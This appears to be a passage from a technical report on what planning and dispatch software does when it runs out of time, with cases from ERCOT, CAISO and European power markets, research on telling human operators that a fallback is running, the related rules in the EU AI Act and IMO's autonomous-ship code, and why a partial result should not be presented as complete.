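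The third failure is easy to miss because the dispatch program still appears available, although its results are invalid. The failed program is also the one that would have started the default.

In the last two cases, the operator telephones one of the companies and orders it to hold the grid's frequency with its own plants. This default does not need ERCOT's control software, so it can still work when everything else has failed. The operator looks for a company with plenty of unused capacity if demand is rising, or one whose plants can reduce their output a lot if demand is falling. When that company starts to run out of room, the operator orders another to help.

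The manual is a set of instructions, so it doesn't record how often ERCOT has needed them or how well they worked. California publishes more about its failures.

### California: reusing earlier results

CAISO runs a market every five minutes and another every fifteen. CAISO's *Section 7 System Operations Under Normal and Emergency Conditions* (2026), part of the operator's legally binding rules, lists which earlier results replace missing ones:

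| Missing results | How long | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute market | Under an hour | The preceding five-minute results |
| Five-minute market | An hour or more | The fifteen-minute results |
| Fifteen-minute market | Under an hour | The preceding fifteen-minute results |
| Fifteen-minute market | An hour or more | The average of the five-minute results |
| Both markets | An hour or more | Day-ahead results for the same hour |

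If none of these rules applies, CAISO uses the most recent interval with acceptable results. The order makes sense because a five-minute-old dispatch is usually closer to current needs than a plan made the day before, but an hour-old dispatch may not be.

Nobody knows at the first failure whether eleven more will follow. The rule for long failures is therefore easier to use for filling in prices and payments afterwards than for directing plants at the time. CAISO can direct plants through manual instructions, which it calls exceptional dispatch. It can also remove a bid that is causing trouble, copy bids from the previous day or suspend the market. Its choice depends on the cause of the failure and how long the repair is likely to take.

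CAISO's *Market Disruption Report* (2022) lists 128 failures between 16 September and 15 October 2022. Of these, 119 were in the five-minute market (RTD), which is 1.4% of the 8,640 five-minute intervals in those 30 days. Many entries give the cause as "application time-out", meaning that the software did not finish in time, and add that CAISO filled in the results under the rules above. Others read "RTD results were blocked and previous solution used", with no reason for the blocking. A few failures resulted from planned work, such as installing a software patch or a new model of the network.

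The time-outs came in clusters. On at least 13 occasions, exactly three consecutive five-minute runs timed out. If the month's 119 failures had occurred independently, three in a row would be expected about once in four years. The report does not explain the pattern, but possibly a run that hangs also delays the runs after it. Because the time-outs clustered, an average failure rate would be a misleading guide to how long plants have to follow old instructions, as it was for the drone whose late commands bunched together.

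Reusing the last dispatch is the grid's version of holding the last command, and the resulting error depends on how fast demand is changing. If demand rises by 80 megawatts every five minutes, the old dispatch falls another 80 megawatts short with each missed interval. In the eighth hour of 28 September 2022, CAISO blocked the results of nine of the twelve intervals, including the first six. If demand had been rising at that example rate, the first six missed intervals would have left a shortfall of 480 megawatts. If demand had been flat, there would have been no shortfall, but the report would still list six disruptions.

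### When one plant stops the whole market

Some of California's failures are unrelated to speed. CAISO's October 2025 presentation, *Market Performance and Planning Forum*, explains that the entire market can have no feasible solution if one plant cannot satisfy a set of constraints.

Suppose a plant is producing 200 megawatts and can change its output by at most 10 per five-minute interval. Another constraint, perhaps based on faulty data, requires it to produce at least 230 in the next interval. The plant can reach only 210, so the constraints conflict by 20 megawatts. Until late 2025, CAISO's staff could remove such a plant from the market. The other plants then received instructions as usual. The excluded plant received none, and CAISO paid it for whatever it produced.

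On 13 November 2025, CAISO introduced software that finds the conflicting constraint, measures the size of the conflict and relaxes the constraint by that amount, so that the market has a solution for every plant. In the example, the outcome depends on which constraint the software relaxes. If it lowers the minimum output by 20 megawatts, it dispatches the plant at 210 megawatts, which the plant can produce. If it relaxes the limit on how quickly the plant can change its output, it dispatches the plant at 230 megawatts, and the plant will fall 20 megawatts short.

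CAISO acknowledged in a January 2026 presentation that a plant with a relaxed constraint may sometimes be unable to follow its dispatch, although it expects this to be rare and possibly minor. In its October proposal, CAISO had planned to avoid the problem in the five-minute market by replacing that plant's new instruction with its previous one. The plant in the example would stay at 200 megawatts, which it can do, but the other plants' instructions would still assume that it was producing more. In the January presentation, CAISO describes an "optimal dispatch" for the plant and leaves out the replacement step, so it is unclear which version it adopted.

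Either version is probably better than a failed market run. Regulation normally handles much more than a shortfall of 20 or 30 megawatts at one plant, whereas a failed run leaves every plant with old instructions. The market software already treats the balance between supply and demand similarly. When ordinary offers fall short of forecast demand, it covers small, temporary shortages with regulation and applies a penalty price, according to CAISO's *Market Software Metrics* (2026).

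But relaxing a constraint is safe only if the grid and its plants can tolerate the violation. A limit on how quickly a plant warms up may protect its turbine from damage, and the plant's staff would have to refuse an instruction that broke it. The solver's output would look the same whether or not the violation was tolerable, unless it showed which constraint the software relaxed and by how much.

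### Why the number of failures rose again

By late January 2026, the new software had prevented six disruptions in the five-minute market. The monthly totals are harder to interpret. CAISO counted 35 disruptions in November 2025, the month of the change, and 8 in December. CAISO (2026) reported 20 in January. Software patches caused the failures on the worst day of December and the worst day of January, and relaxing constraints would not have prevented them.

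CAISO (2026) reported that the total reached 27 in March and 63 in April, before falling to 44 in May. On 15 April alone there were 24, equal to two-thirds of the increase from March, including 16 in the five-minute market and 7 in the fifteen-minute market. The monthly summaries give no causes for the increases. CAISO has 17 market runs an hour, including the hourly market, so the total was about 0.2% of all runs in March and about 0.5% in April.

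These figures therefore do not show whether the November change worked. It removed one cause of failure, but others, such as patches and time-outs, continued to vary. A log listing a cause for each interval, like the 2022 log, would allow a fairer comparison.

From 6 July 2026, CAISO's fifteen-minute market repeatedly failed to finish and publish its results on time. CAISO's *Market Update Meeting Minutes* (2026) attributes this to the database, which was refreshing too many stored summaries of its data too often and delaying everything else. CAISO and its suppliers searched the system's logs with the help of AI tools, removed overlapping processes and made the refreshes less frequent. They installed the fixes on 26 July, and by the meeting on 6 August no further fifteen-minute runs had gone missing. A similar problem with database refreshes at midnight had affected the five-minute market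 in the first hour of the day, and CAISO fixed it on 1 August.

The right remedy here was to stop the unnecessary database refreshes, not to set a stricter time limit on the solver. If a run has 15 minutes and the database uses 10 of them, an engineer who looks only at the solver may cut its time from 6 minutes to 4 and leave the refreshes in place. As with the vehicle planners, someone has to measure the whole cycle, including the time it takes to publish the result.

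### Europe: a search that stops and a market that splits

Europe's day-ahead market has more time than a five-minute dispatch, but a much larger problem to solve. The Single Day-Ahead Coupling uses a program called Euphemia to calculate the next day's prices and cross-border flows all at once, based on orders submitted to power exchanges across most of the continent.

Many of the orders are blocks, which the market has to accept in full or reject. This makes it harder to find prices that satisfy the market's rules. Suppose a plant offers a 100-megawatt block at €50 per megawatt-hour. The market price would be €55 without the block, but the extra supply would push it down to €45, and the plant would lose money. The rules forbid accepting a block at a loss, so Euphemia has to reject it, even though the plant would have made a profit at the resulting price of €55.

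Euphemia searches through combinations of blocks with a form of branch and bound, and tests whether valid prices exist for each promising combination. It is designed to find a first valid solution quickly, then look for better ones until it has ruled out all the alternatives or reached a limit, usually on running time. The exchanges then use the best solution found. Reaching the time limit is therefore a normal way for the calculation to end, and causes no emergency as long as Euphemia has found a valid solution.

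NEMO Committee's *SDAC Fallback Manual*, from the organisation that represents the exchanges, explains what happens otherwise. A version that applied from November 2025 until May 2026 gave the usual calculation time as 30 minutes, followed by up to 8 minutes in which the exchanges check the results. The exchanges publish preliminary results and then confirm them about ten minutes later, together with the companies that run the transmission grids. If someone rejects the preliminary results at this stage, the exchanges cancel them and produce new ones. The manual lists a longer calculation as one possible reason for delay, alongside technical faults and missing data. Its deadlines were:

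| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Traders can no longer change their orders |
| 12:55 | Preliminary results are due, or traders receive a first warning of delay |
| 13:00 | An exchange with an unresolved fault leaves the joint market |
| 13:50 | Traders receive a warning that the whole market may split |
| 14:10 | If the exchanges have not published and confirmed preliminary results, they cancel the 15:00 intraday auction |
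| 14:20 | If there are still no final results, the whole market splits |

The deadline is soft for 85 minutes and then becomes hard. Euphemia and its operators therefore have a long time to recover, but each minute they use leaves traders and grid companies with a minute less later in the afternoon.

The split is called decoupling. In a partial decoupling, the affected exchanges or borders drop out and the rest stay coupled. The remaining exchanges reopen their order books for 15 minutes because traders may want to change their bids. Euphemia then needs at least another 20 minutes to solve the smaller problem. In a full decoupling, exchanges run local or regional auctions instead. Most publish results by about 15:00, but the Nordic and Baltic countries try to stay coupled with one another and may need until 20:00.

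For many borders, traders bid for transmission capacity in advance through "shadow auctions", which take effect only if the border leaves the joint market. The organisers can publish the results within minutes of a decoupling. For some other cables, the capacity goes to the later intraday market. This fallback is more elaborate than repeating yesterday's result, and it uses information from the same day.

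A shadow auction is still less efficient than solving the markets together. Suppose electricity costs €40 in one country and €90 in its neighbour. The joint market would send power towards the higher price until the cable was full or the prices were equal. In a shadow auction, traders have to bid for space on the cable before they know either price. If they guess badly, some capacity may go unused or carry power towards the lower price.

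The most prominent recent decoupling was in June 2024, when part of the market split because order books were missing. Euphemia cannot match orders it has not received, so a faster algorithm would have made no difference.

### A delay of four minutes

Europe also holds intraday auctions, in which traders adjust their positions after the day-ahead results. In 2025, the first of these auctions, at 15:00, largely failed three times because a calculation in Spain was late.

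The late program checked a solution rather than computing one. After each day-ahead auction, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, runs a security analysis to test whether its network can safely carry the resulting flows. OMIE, the exchange for Spain and Portugal, needs this analysis before it can take part in the 15:00 auction. On 15 July, the analysis took exceptionally long. The NEMO Committee's *SIDC OPSCOM Report on Automatic Partial Decoupling* (2025) states that OMIE told the other exchanges at 14:58 that it could not take part. At 15:12, the auction system automatically decoupled every area except Italy and Greece. This cancelled the auction from Portugal to Finland.

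The organisers concluded that the auction was too sensitive to local problems and considered whether it could go ahead without OMIE. On 24 July, before they had changed the rules, the Spanish analysis was late again for the same reason, and the same areas dropped out at 15:12. The NEMO Committee reported that the exchanges and grid operators then agreed on a temporary procedure that would exclude only OMIE. Red Eléctrica also introduced measures to warn OMIE early enough if the analysis would be late.

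The third failure, on 14 October, began with late day-ahead results. They came out at 13:12, so Red Eléctrica started its security analysis 17 minutes late. According to NEMO Committee, the analysis finished four minutes after its deadline. If it had started on time and taken just as long, it would have finished 13 minutes early. Again, only Italy and Greece stayed in the auction. Red Eléctrica had given its warning after the deadline for removing an exchange in advance, which may be why the organisers could not exclude OMIE alone.

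The 17-minute day-ahead delay was acceptable under that market's own rules, which allowed much longer ones. It became a failure only because the next process could absorb less delay than the day-ahead market was allowed to cause. Designers who set a fallback deadline therefore have to consider who needs the result next. If the day-ahead market can run 85 minutes late but the Spanish analysis can absorb only 13, then 13 minutes is the real limit for anyone who depends on the 15:00 auction.

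The default was also far too broad, since a four-minute delay in one country cancelled an auction covering more than twenty countries. The CAISO market had the same weakness when one plant's constraints could leave every plant without new instructions, as did the British air traffic system that stopped because of a single flight plan. Isolating the faulty part is harder in an auction than in a queue of flight plans, because removing Spain and Portugal changes the flows and prices elsewhere. Recalculating these takes time, so the organisers have to prepare the smaller auction in advance if it is to start on time.

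### What the failures cost

All these records contain much more information about how often failures happen than about the harm they do. The European reports give the minute each area left the auction, but not how much electricity traders had wanted to buy or sell, or what they paid instead. Traders had other options. Cross-border continuous trading reopens after a cancelled auction, and after the failure on 15 July OMIE confirmed that the next two auctions would not be affected. The cost may have been small, but the reports contain no figures to check this.

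California publishes more data. Between March and April 2026, disruptions rose from 27 to 63. CAISO (2026) reported that over the same period the volume of exceptional dispatch fell from 134,011 to 85,761 megawatt-hours. The share of five-minute prices above $250 fell from 0.49% to 0.10%. In May, disruptions fell while exceptional dispatch rose to 99,720 megawatt-hours. These totals are a poor basis for estimating the effect of disruptions, because they would suggest that more failures make the grid run more smoothly.

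Other factors probably matter more. Operators use exceptional dispatch for many reasons, and peak demand was slightly lower in April. About 60 failed runs out of more than 12,000 that month are too few to stand out in a monthly total, even if some did real harm.

The fallback can also hide a shortage from the price record. When a five-minute run fails, CAISO fills the gap with the previous interval's results. Suppose the price was $40 and a plant then broke down, so that a successful run would have produced a price of $900. The record for the missed interval would still show $40, even though the shortage was real and regulation had to cover it.

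Relaxing constraints has a similar effect on the count of disruptions. Each of the six cases that CAISO prevented would previously have counted as a failure. Now the market publishes a result and the case is not counted, even if one plant could not follow its instructions. This is probably a real improvement, but CAISO would have to publish how often plants with relaxed constraints missed their targets, and by how much, to confirm it.

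Trying to keep to the schedule can also cause harm. During the day-ahead market run for 29 July 2026, CAISO found duplicate virtual bids, which are purely financial bets on the difference between day-ahead and real-time prices. Staff used a workaround to delete the duplicates and resume processing, but it deleted all the virtual bids, and the market cleared without them. A count of missing results would not include this case, because the market produced a full set of results from incomplete input. CAISO said it could not rerun the market to restore the bids. A week later it was still assessing the effect on prices, and it has since added checks to catch the problem before publication.

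A better measure would compare what happened with what the solver would have chosen. If an operator has saved the inputs to a failed run, it can let the solver finish afterwards without a deadline. Suppose this shows that the reused dispatch was 240 megawatts short for five minutes, which is 20 megawatt-hours. If energy from regulation cost $60 more per megawatt-hour than the energy the solver would have bought, the failure cost $1,200. The same comparison could show whether the old dispatch overloaded a power line, which may matter far more than the extra cost.

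Such a calculation would also help operators set their deadlines. ERCOT's 425 seconds is a compromise between switching too early, when a good solution may be seconds away, and waiting until regulation has nearly run out. Operators who recorded how far an old dispatch drifts from the best one at different times of day could justify a shorter wait during the evening rise in demand and a longer one at night.

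## Telling human operators that a fallback is running

ERCOT calls power companies on a hotline to tell them that emergency base points have replaced normal dispatch. Without such a notice, people carry on as if the main program were still in control. The remote operator of an autonomous ship might expect it to steer around a fishing boat when it is in fact following an old route.

Disclosure means giving the people responsible for a system the information they need about its fallback. They need different information at different times:

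| Moment | What people need to know |
|---|---|
| Before use | What the default does, what triggers it and how they will recognise it |
| At the switch | That the fallback has taken over, and whether they have to act |
| During the fallback | What the machine is doing now, and how long it can continue |
| At the end | Who or what is in control again |
| Afterwards | When each switch happened, why, and who responded |

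Designers can easily forget to announce when a fallback ends. Suppose the ship's operator starts watching for small boats because the planner has stopped avoiding them. If nobody tells the operator that the planner has started avoiding them again, the operator may give orders that conflict with it. An operator who wrongly assumes that it has resumed will stop watching too early.

### What a notice should contain

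Suppose the ship's planner runs out of time at 14:32 in a busy strait. The default is to follow the last checked route at 5 knots. That route covers another 2 nautical miles, which takes 24 minutes, and the ship needs 6 minutes to stop. Someone therefore has to decide by 14:50.

A bad notice would be "Warning 4107: planner exception. Safe mode active." A good one would contain six pieces of information:

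| Information | Wording |
|---|---|
| The fallback is active | "Fallback active" |
| Since when | "since 14:32." |
| Why | "The planner found no new route before its deadline." |
| What the ship is doing | "The ship is following its last checked route at 5 knots." |
| What the operator should do | "Choose a new route or order a stop" |
| By when | "by 14:50. Otherwise the ship will stop by itself." |

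The bad notice is accurate, but "safe mode" suggests that the operator can relax when the ship has only 24 minutes of checked route left.

The reason for the fallback affects what the operator should do. If the planner was merely slow, another attempt may succeed. If it proved that no route meets its constraints, waiting will help only if the traffic changes. If a radar failed, the operator should also distrust the positions on the screen. The software may be unable to determine the reason, so the notice should state only what the software has established. For example, it can include "no new route before the deadline", but should leave out "traffic too dense" if that is a guess.

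In May 2026 the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Under the code, an alert should give operators enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. An audible alert should also lead them to the workstation for the function that raised it. Warning 4107 would not give operators that information or lead them to the right workstation.

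### The argument for disclosure

The case for telling people about a fallback has three premises:

1. People act on what they believe the automation is doing.
2. A silent switch to a fallback makes that belief false.
3. People with a true belief act better.

Trent Victor and colleagues tested something close to the first premise on a test track in 2018. Their 76 participants supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid a stationary object, and 21 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. The researchers had told some drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road, but neither measure prevented the crashes. The drivers seem to have relied on what the car had done so far. Explaining a system's limits before use is therefore a weak substitute for notifying the operator when something changes.

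The second premise could fail if people noticed the switch by themselves. Aviation researchers call this mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. When mode awareness breaks down, the crew can experience an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something they did not expect.

In a 2007 study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots as each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the indicators of what the automation was doing. They often missed automatic mode changes, and sometimes they looked at an indicator without working out what it meant for the flight. The displays showed these changes, so a fallback with no indicator would presumably be even harder to notice.

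A mistake like this contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in July 2013. The pilots expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed, but an earlier action had put it into a mode that left the engines at idle. The cockpit display showed the name of the mode. The aircraft slowed to 103 knots, below its target of 137, and hit a seawall. Three of the 307 people on board died.

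People monitor automation less closely when it rarely fails. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to do two tasks by hand while an automated system monitored engine gauges. The volunteers caught 33% of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The problem did not appear when watching the gauges was their only task. Remote operators and drivers usually have other things to do, so they are most likely to miss a fallback when the planner almost always works.

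A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, as a planner does.

Evidence for the third premise is more mixed. In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group had a display that continuously showed how well the car could cope. On average, this group took control faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. In 2007 Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee found that drivers using adaptive cruise control braked faster and more consistently when a display showed how the system was behaving. Both displays ran continuously, so the experiments support disclosure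 in general more than an alarm at the switch to a fallback.

An accurate notice can also fail to help. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in June 2009, the autopilot disconnected with an audible warning, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections. One pilot read out the new mode within about 20 seconds. The crew still pulled the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. They knew the automation had changed but not what to do next, although their procedures gave the correct response, which was to hold a suitable pitch and engine power. A notice should therefore include the action it requires, or at least direct people to one they have practised.

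### Apollo 11's program alarms

Operators can still use a poor notice if they have prepared for it. On 20 July 1969, as the Apollo 11 lunar module descended towards the Moon, its computer displayed the alarm code 1202. The computer had run out of memory for new jobs, partly because unnecessary signals from a radar were taking up processing time. Its default was to restart, drop less important jobs and continue with those that guided the landing.

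The code gave Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin none of this information. They did not know whether the computer was still guiding them properly, and Armstrong asked mission control for an explanation. Mission control told them they could continue just under half a minute after they first reported an alarm.

Mission control could answer so quickly because controllers had made a mistake in a simulation earlier that month. They had called off a landing over a similar alarm when they could safely have continued. Jack Garman, a computer specialist, then wrote a list of the possible alarms and the right response to each. During the real landing, Garman and the guidance officer Steve Bales recognised the code and judged that the landing could go on as long as the alarms did not become continuous.

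Four more alarms followed before the landing. Aldrin noticed that they seemed to occur when a particular number was on the display, and mission control offered to monitor that number instead, which reduced the computer's load. The notice itself was bad, but Garman's list made up for it by providing disclosure before use. This worked because experts were listening and the crew had half a minute to spare.

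### When only seconds remain

A notice may be useless if the operator has no time to respond. Takeover times, the delays between a car's request and the driver taking back control, show how long drivers need. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019. The average takeover time was 2.7 seconds, in which a car on a motorway travels about 80 metres, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a request that was only visual, and more slowly if they were holding a phone or other device.

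Urgency also shortened the response, so experiments on emergencies may underestimate how long drivers ordinarily take. In a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers asked to take over without time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Even a quick takeover does not immediately restore good driving. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering.

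The objection is therefore right about the first few seconds. If a pedestrian is one second away, the car has to brake without help, and any default that depends on the driver's response will fail. But the notice can be useful afterwards. A driver who feels the car brake for no obvious reason may press the accelerator, and a short message such as "Braking: pedestrian ahead" might prevent this. If the car then stops in a traffic lane, someone also has to decide what to do next.

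The available time should determine the form of the notice. The limits in this table are a rough guide based on the takeover studies:

| Time before harm | What the default has to do | What the notice should do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 seconds | Handle the danger alone | Explain the action as it happens |
| 3 to 10 seconds | Handle the danger, but let a person take over | Use sound or vibration and name one action |
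| 10 seconds to a minute | Keep the machine safe until someone responds | Request a takeover and show the time left |
| Several minutes | Keep the machine safe while someone decides | Give all six pieces of information and the options |

A planner can also give the operator more time by sending the notice earlier. If the ship's planner switches to its fallback after three missed deadlines, a warning after the second lets the operator start studying the traffic before the switch. However, many of these early warnings will not be followed by a switch.

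### When notices come too often

People may ignore notices if they receive too many. The drone controller that Dao and colleagues tested used its fallback for at least 72 commands a minute. Nobody could read a notice for each one, and most of the fallbacks ended too quickly for a person to respond.

When designers do not limit alarms, hospital staff get too many of them. In a 2014 study of five intensive care units over 31 days, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms the team checked, 89% were false. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 112 primary care clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

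Unreliable warnings can be worse than none. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and found that people with an automated diagnostic aid generally did worse than people without one if the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. A notice that a fallback is running is rarely false, but it may be unnecessary, and an operator who has dismissed 50 unnecessary notices may dismiss the next one too.

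Designers can record every switch and alert a person only when that person's task changes. The system could notify the operator when the fallback lasts longer than a set time, has a deadline or visibly changes how the machine behaves. It could group several switches within a minute into one notice.

Suppose a fallback starts 200 times a day and four of these cases need a human decision. If the operator receives a notice every time, only 2% of the notices require action. Filtering out fallbacks that end within ten seconds might leave 12 notices, a third of which require action if all four important cases remain. However, the filter may remove one of those four. Engineers can check this against past records before they introduce the filter, but only if the system has recorded the brief fallbacks too.

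Similarly, IMO says that one situation should produce only one alert where practicable, and that the system should minimise the number of high-priority alerts. An abnormal situation that affects several ships should count as an alarm. If 40 ships lose their connection together, one alarm about the shared fault is more useful than 40 separate ones. Even a single alarm won't help if all the remote staff are already busy, as they were during the San Francisco power cut.

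### When silence counts as an answer

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished automation that acts only if a person approves from automation that acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Both designs can show the operator the same message, but if the operator doesn't respond, only the second will act.

An operator who doesn't respond may agree, but may also be away, busy with another ship or still thinking. Suppose a system makes 2,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful. The operator sees 90% of the proposals in time, approves every good one among them and rejects 90% of the harmful ones.

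| Rule | Harmful proposals carried out | Good proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means yes | 19 | 0 |
| Silence means no | 9 | 190 |

Treating silence as refusal prevents 10 harmful actions and blocks 190 good ones, so it is the better rule if a harmful action is more than 19 times as bad as blocking a good one. If the operator saw only half the proposals, the rule would prevent 50 harmful actions and block 950 good ones, which is the same ratio. An inattentive operator makes the choice of rule matter more, but which rule is better depends on how common harmful proposals are and how much harm they do.

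The calculation assumes that people judge a proposal the same way under both rules, but research on defaults suggests that they don't. When Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people in 2003 whether they would donate their organs, 42% agreed if they had to opt in and 82% if they had to opt out. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option if it was the default. Most of these studies concern consumers and citizens, so the effect on trained operators may be smaller. But if it also occurs in control rooms, operators will veto fewer harmful proposals than they would have refused to approve.

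Treating silence as refusal can also be dangerous. A ship on a collision course must not wait for permission to turn if its operator has fainted. The action that follows silence therefore has to be safe to take without anyone's consent. Train designers have long applied this principle by making trains brake if the driver stops responding to a vigilance device.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, applies it to cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. When the car requests a takeover, it must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 60 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in ten seconds, so it has to keep driving safely throughout. According to the takeover studies above, ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not for the slowest.

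Under the maritime code, the effect of an operator's silence depends on the decision. According to IMO, an autonomous navigation system should not be able to use or modify a voyage plan without the master's approval, so it may not proceed if the master doesn't reply. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, silence is treated as a sign that the first alarm did not get through, and a second should sound in the control stations and throughout the ship. The master should also receive an alert when conditions require a departure from the voyage plan, but the clause does not specify what happens if the master fails to answer. Designers therefore have to provide a fallback that needs no approval, such as slowing down or stopping in a safe place.

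Governments treat silence as consent when the deadline is long. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to a draft regulation on automated driving, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. Six months is enough to read the text and consult experts, but an operator with ten seconds may not finish reading the proposal.

### What the rules require

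The same draft would become UN Regulation 185, which covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the rules in June. They set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles. The objection period runs until the end of January 2027, so the regulation is not yet in force in early December 2026. If it passes, it will take effect on the day of its adoption, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

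The European Union's AI Act has three relevant articles for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to come with clear and complete instructions. These requirements mainly concern disclosure before use.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers human oversight during use, requires that the people in charge be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much. The article does not explicitly require a notice when the system switches to a fallback, but it arguably implies a duty to inform, because an operator can hardly detect an anomaly if the fallback starts silently.

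The European Commission's *Article 15* allows developers to achieve robustness through "backup or fail-safe plans", but does not require them to announce when such a plan takes over.

None of these duties applies yet, because amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, covered by Annex I. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

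The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. In April 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) noted that standards for testing human oversight were still in development. Until these standards exist, a company can only guess what notice would satisfy a regulator.

These articles may not apply to many of the planners in this report. Cars, aircraft and ships' equipment are listed in a part of Annex I whose products are largely exempt, because separate laws cover their safety. The 2026 amendments moved machinery, which probably includes many industrial robots, to that part too.

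Optimisation software may not count as AI under the Act. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) quotes guidelines that exclude systems "used to improve mathematical optimisation". A conventional branch-and-bound program for scheduling power stations might therefore be exempt, while a planner that relies on a neural network might not. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects that the same guidelines accept optimising a cost function as a possible objective of an AI system.

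AI software falls under the electricity rules only if it qualifies as a safety component. The amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, but include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A dispatch program that minimises cost could fit the first description on a normal day and the second during a shortage, so a grid operator would be unwise to base its decision about notices on this legal distinction.

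The maritime code is much more specific about fallbacks. It took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to apply from January 2032.

The code and the AI Act cover the five moments of disclosure unevenly:

| Moment | EU AI Act | Maritime code |
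|---|---|---|
| Before use | Instructions for use | Fallback states and responses defined in advance and open to testing |
| At the switch | No explicit notice | Notice to crew and remote operators |
| During the fallback | Ability to monitor, override and stop the system | Continued notice, with enough time and information to take control |
| At the end | No explicit notice | No explicit notice |
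| Afterwards | Automatic logs, under Article 12 | Logs kept for at least 30 days |

Under the maritime code, people should also receive an alert if the ship needs to enter a fallback state but cannot. This may be the most important alert, because the last automatic protection has failed and only a person can still act.

Spain and the United Arab Emirates' *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) included a provision to store the time of every fallback automatically, both on board and at the remote centre. Under the more general wording of the adopted code, the logs should contain enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions. A good log would meet both descriptions, but the general wording leaves more to the designer, who might record each steering command without marking which came from the fallback. An investigator would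 then have to work out afterwards when the switch happened, and could not easily compare that time with when the crew received the notice.

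## Why a partial result should not be presented as complete

A log of every fallback would still miss many unfinished results, because a planner can run out of time without triggering a fallback. Europe's day-ahead electricity auction, for example, can reach its time limit and publish a valid solution that nobody has proved optimal.

Anyone who passes on a partial result should not claim or imply that it has a property of a complete solution unless someone has established that it does. A complete solution contains every required step, satisfies every constraint and is proven to be the best possible, within stated tolerances. A claim can be a sentence in a report, a green tick on a screen or a file name such as "final schedule". This rule also applies to someone who copies a plan into a spreadsheet and leaves out the solver's warning.

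The rule limits what people claim about a partial result, but it doesn't forbid them to use it. A car can follow an unproved path around a parked lorry if the path passes its safety checks. The rule also differs from the duty to disclose a fallback, because a normal plan can be partial and a fallback can be complete:

| Situation | Fallback to disclose? | Missing property to disclose? |
|---|---|---|
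| A scheduling program proves that its plan is optimal | No | No |
| The program stops at its time limit with a gap of 3% | No | Yes |
| A car follows a fail-safe trajectory to a standstill | Yes | No |
| A grid repeats its last dispatch although demand has risen | Yes | Yes |

The fail-safe trajectory counts as complete because it only has to bring the car to a safe state, and a program has checked the whole path.

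### The argument for the rule

People act differently depending on whether they think a result is complete. Suppose a company delivers oxygen cylinders to ten patients, and its planner returns a route that covers only nine. If the dispatcher knows this at 8 am, they can send the tenth cylinder by taxi for €40. Otherwise, they may not find out until the patient phones that evening, when an emergency delivery costs €400 and the delay has put the patient at risk.

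People who use a plan often can't tell from the plan itself that it is incomplete. *Penalties and Dropping Visits*, a tutorial for Google's OR-Tools software, describes four vehicles that have to serve 16 sites. After a one-second search, the solver leaves out two sites. The sample program prints their numbers above the routes, but without that line a driver would see four ordinary routes and have no reason to suspect a problem. The total could also mislead people, because the program prints an objective of 7,936 but the vehicles travel only 5,936 metres. The other 2,000 points are penalties for the two missing sites.

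A missing proof of optimality is even harder to notice, because the proof is not part of the plan. On one problem in the Land-Doig competition, Gurobi had an optimal plan after five minutes, but only the eight-hour runs proved that it was optimal, which nobody could have learned from the plan alone.

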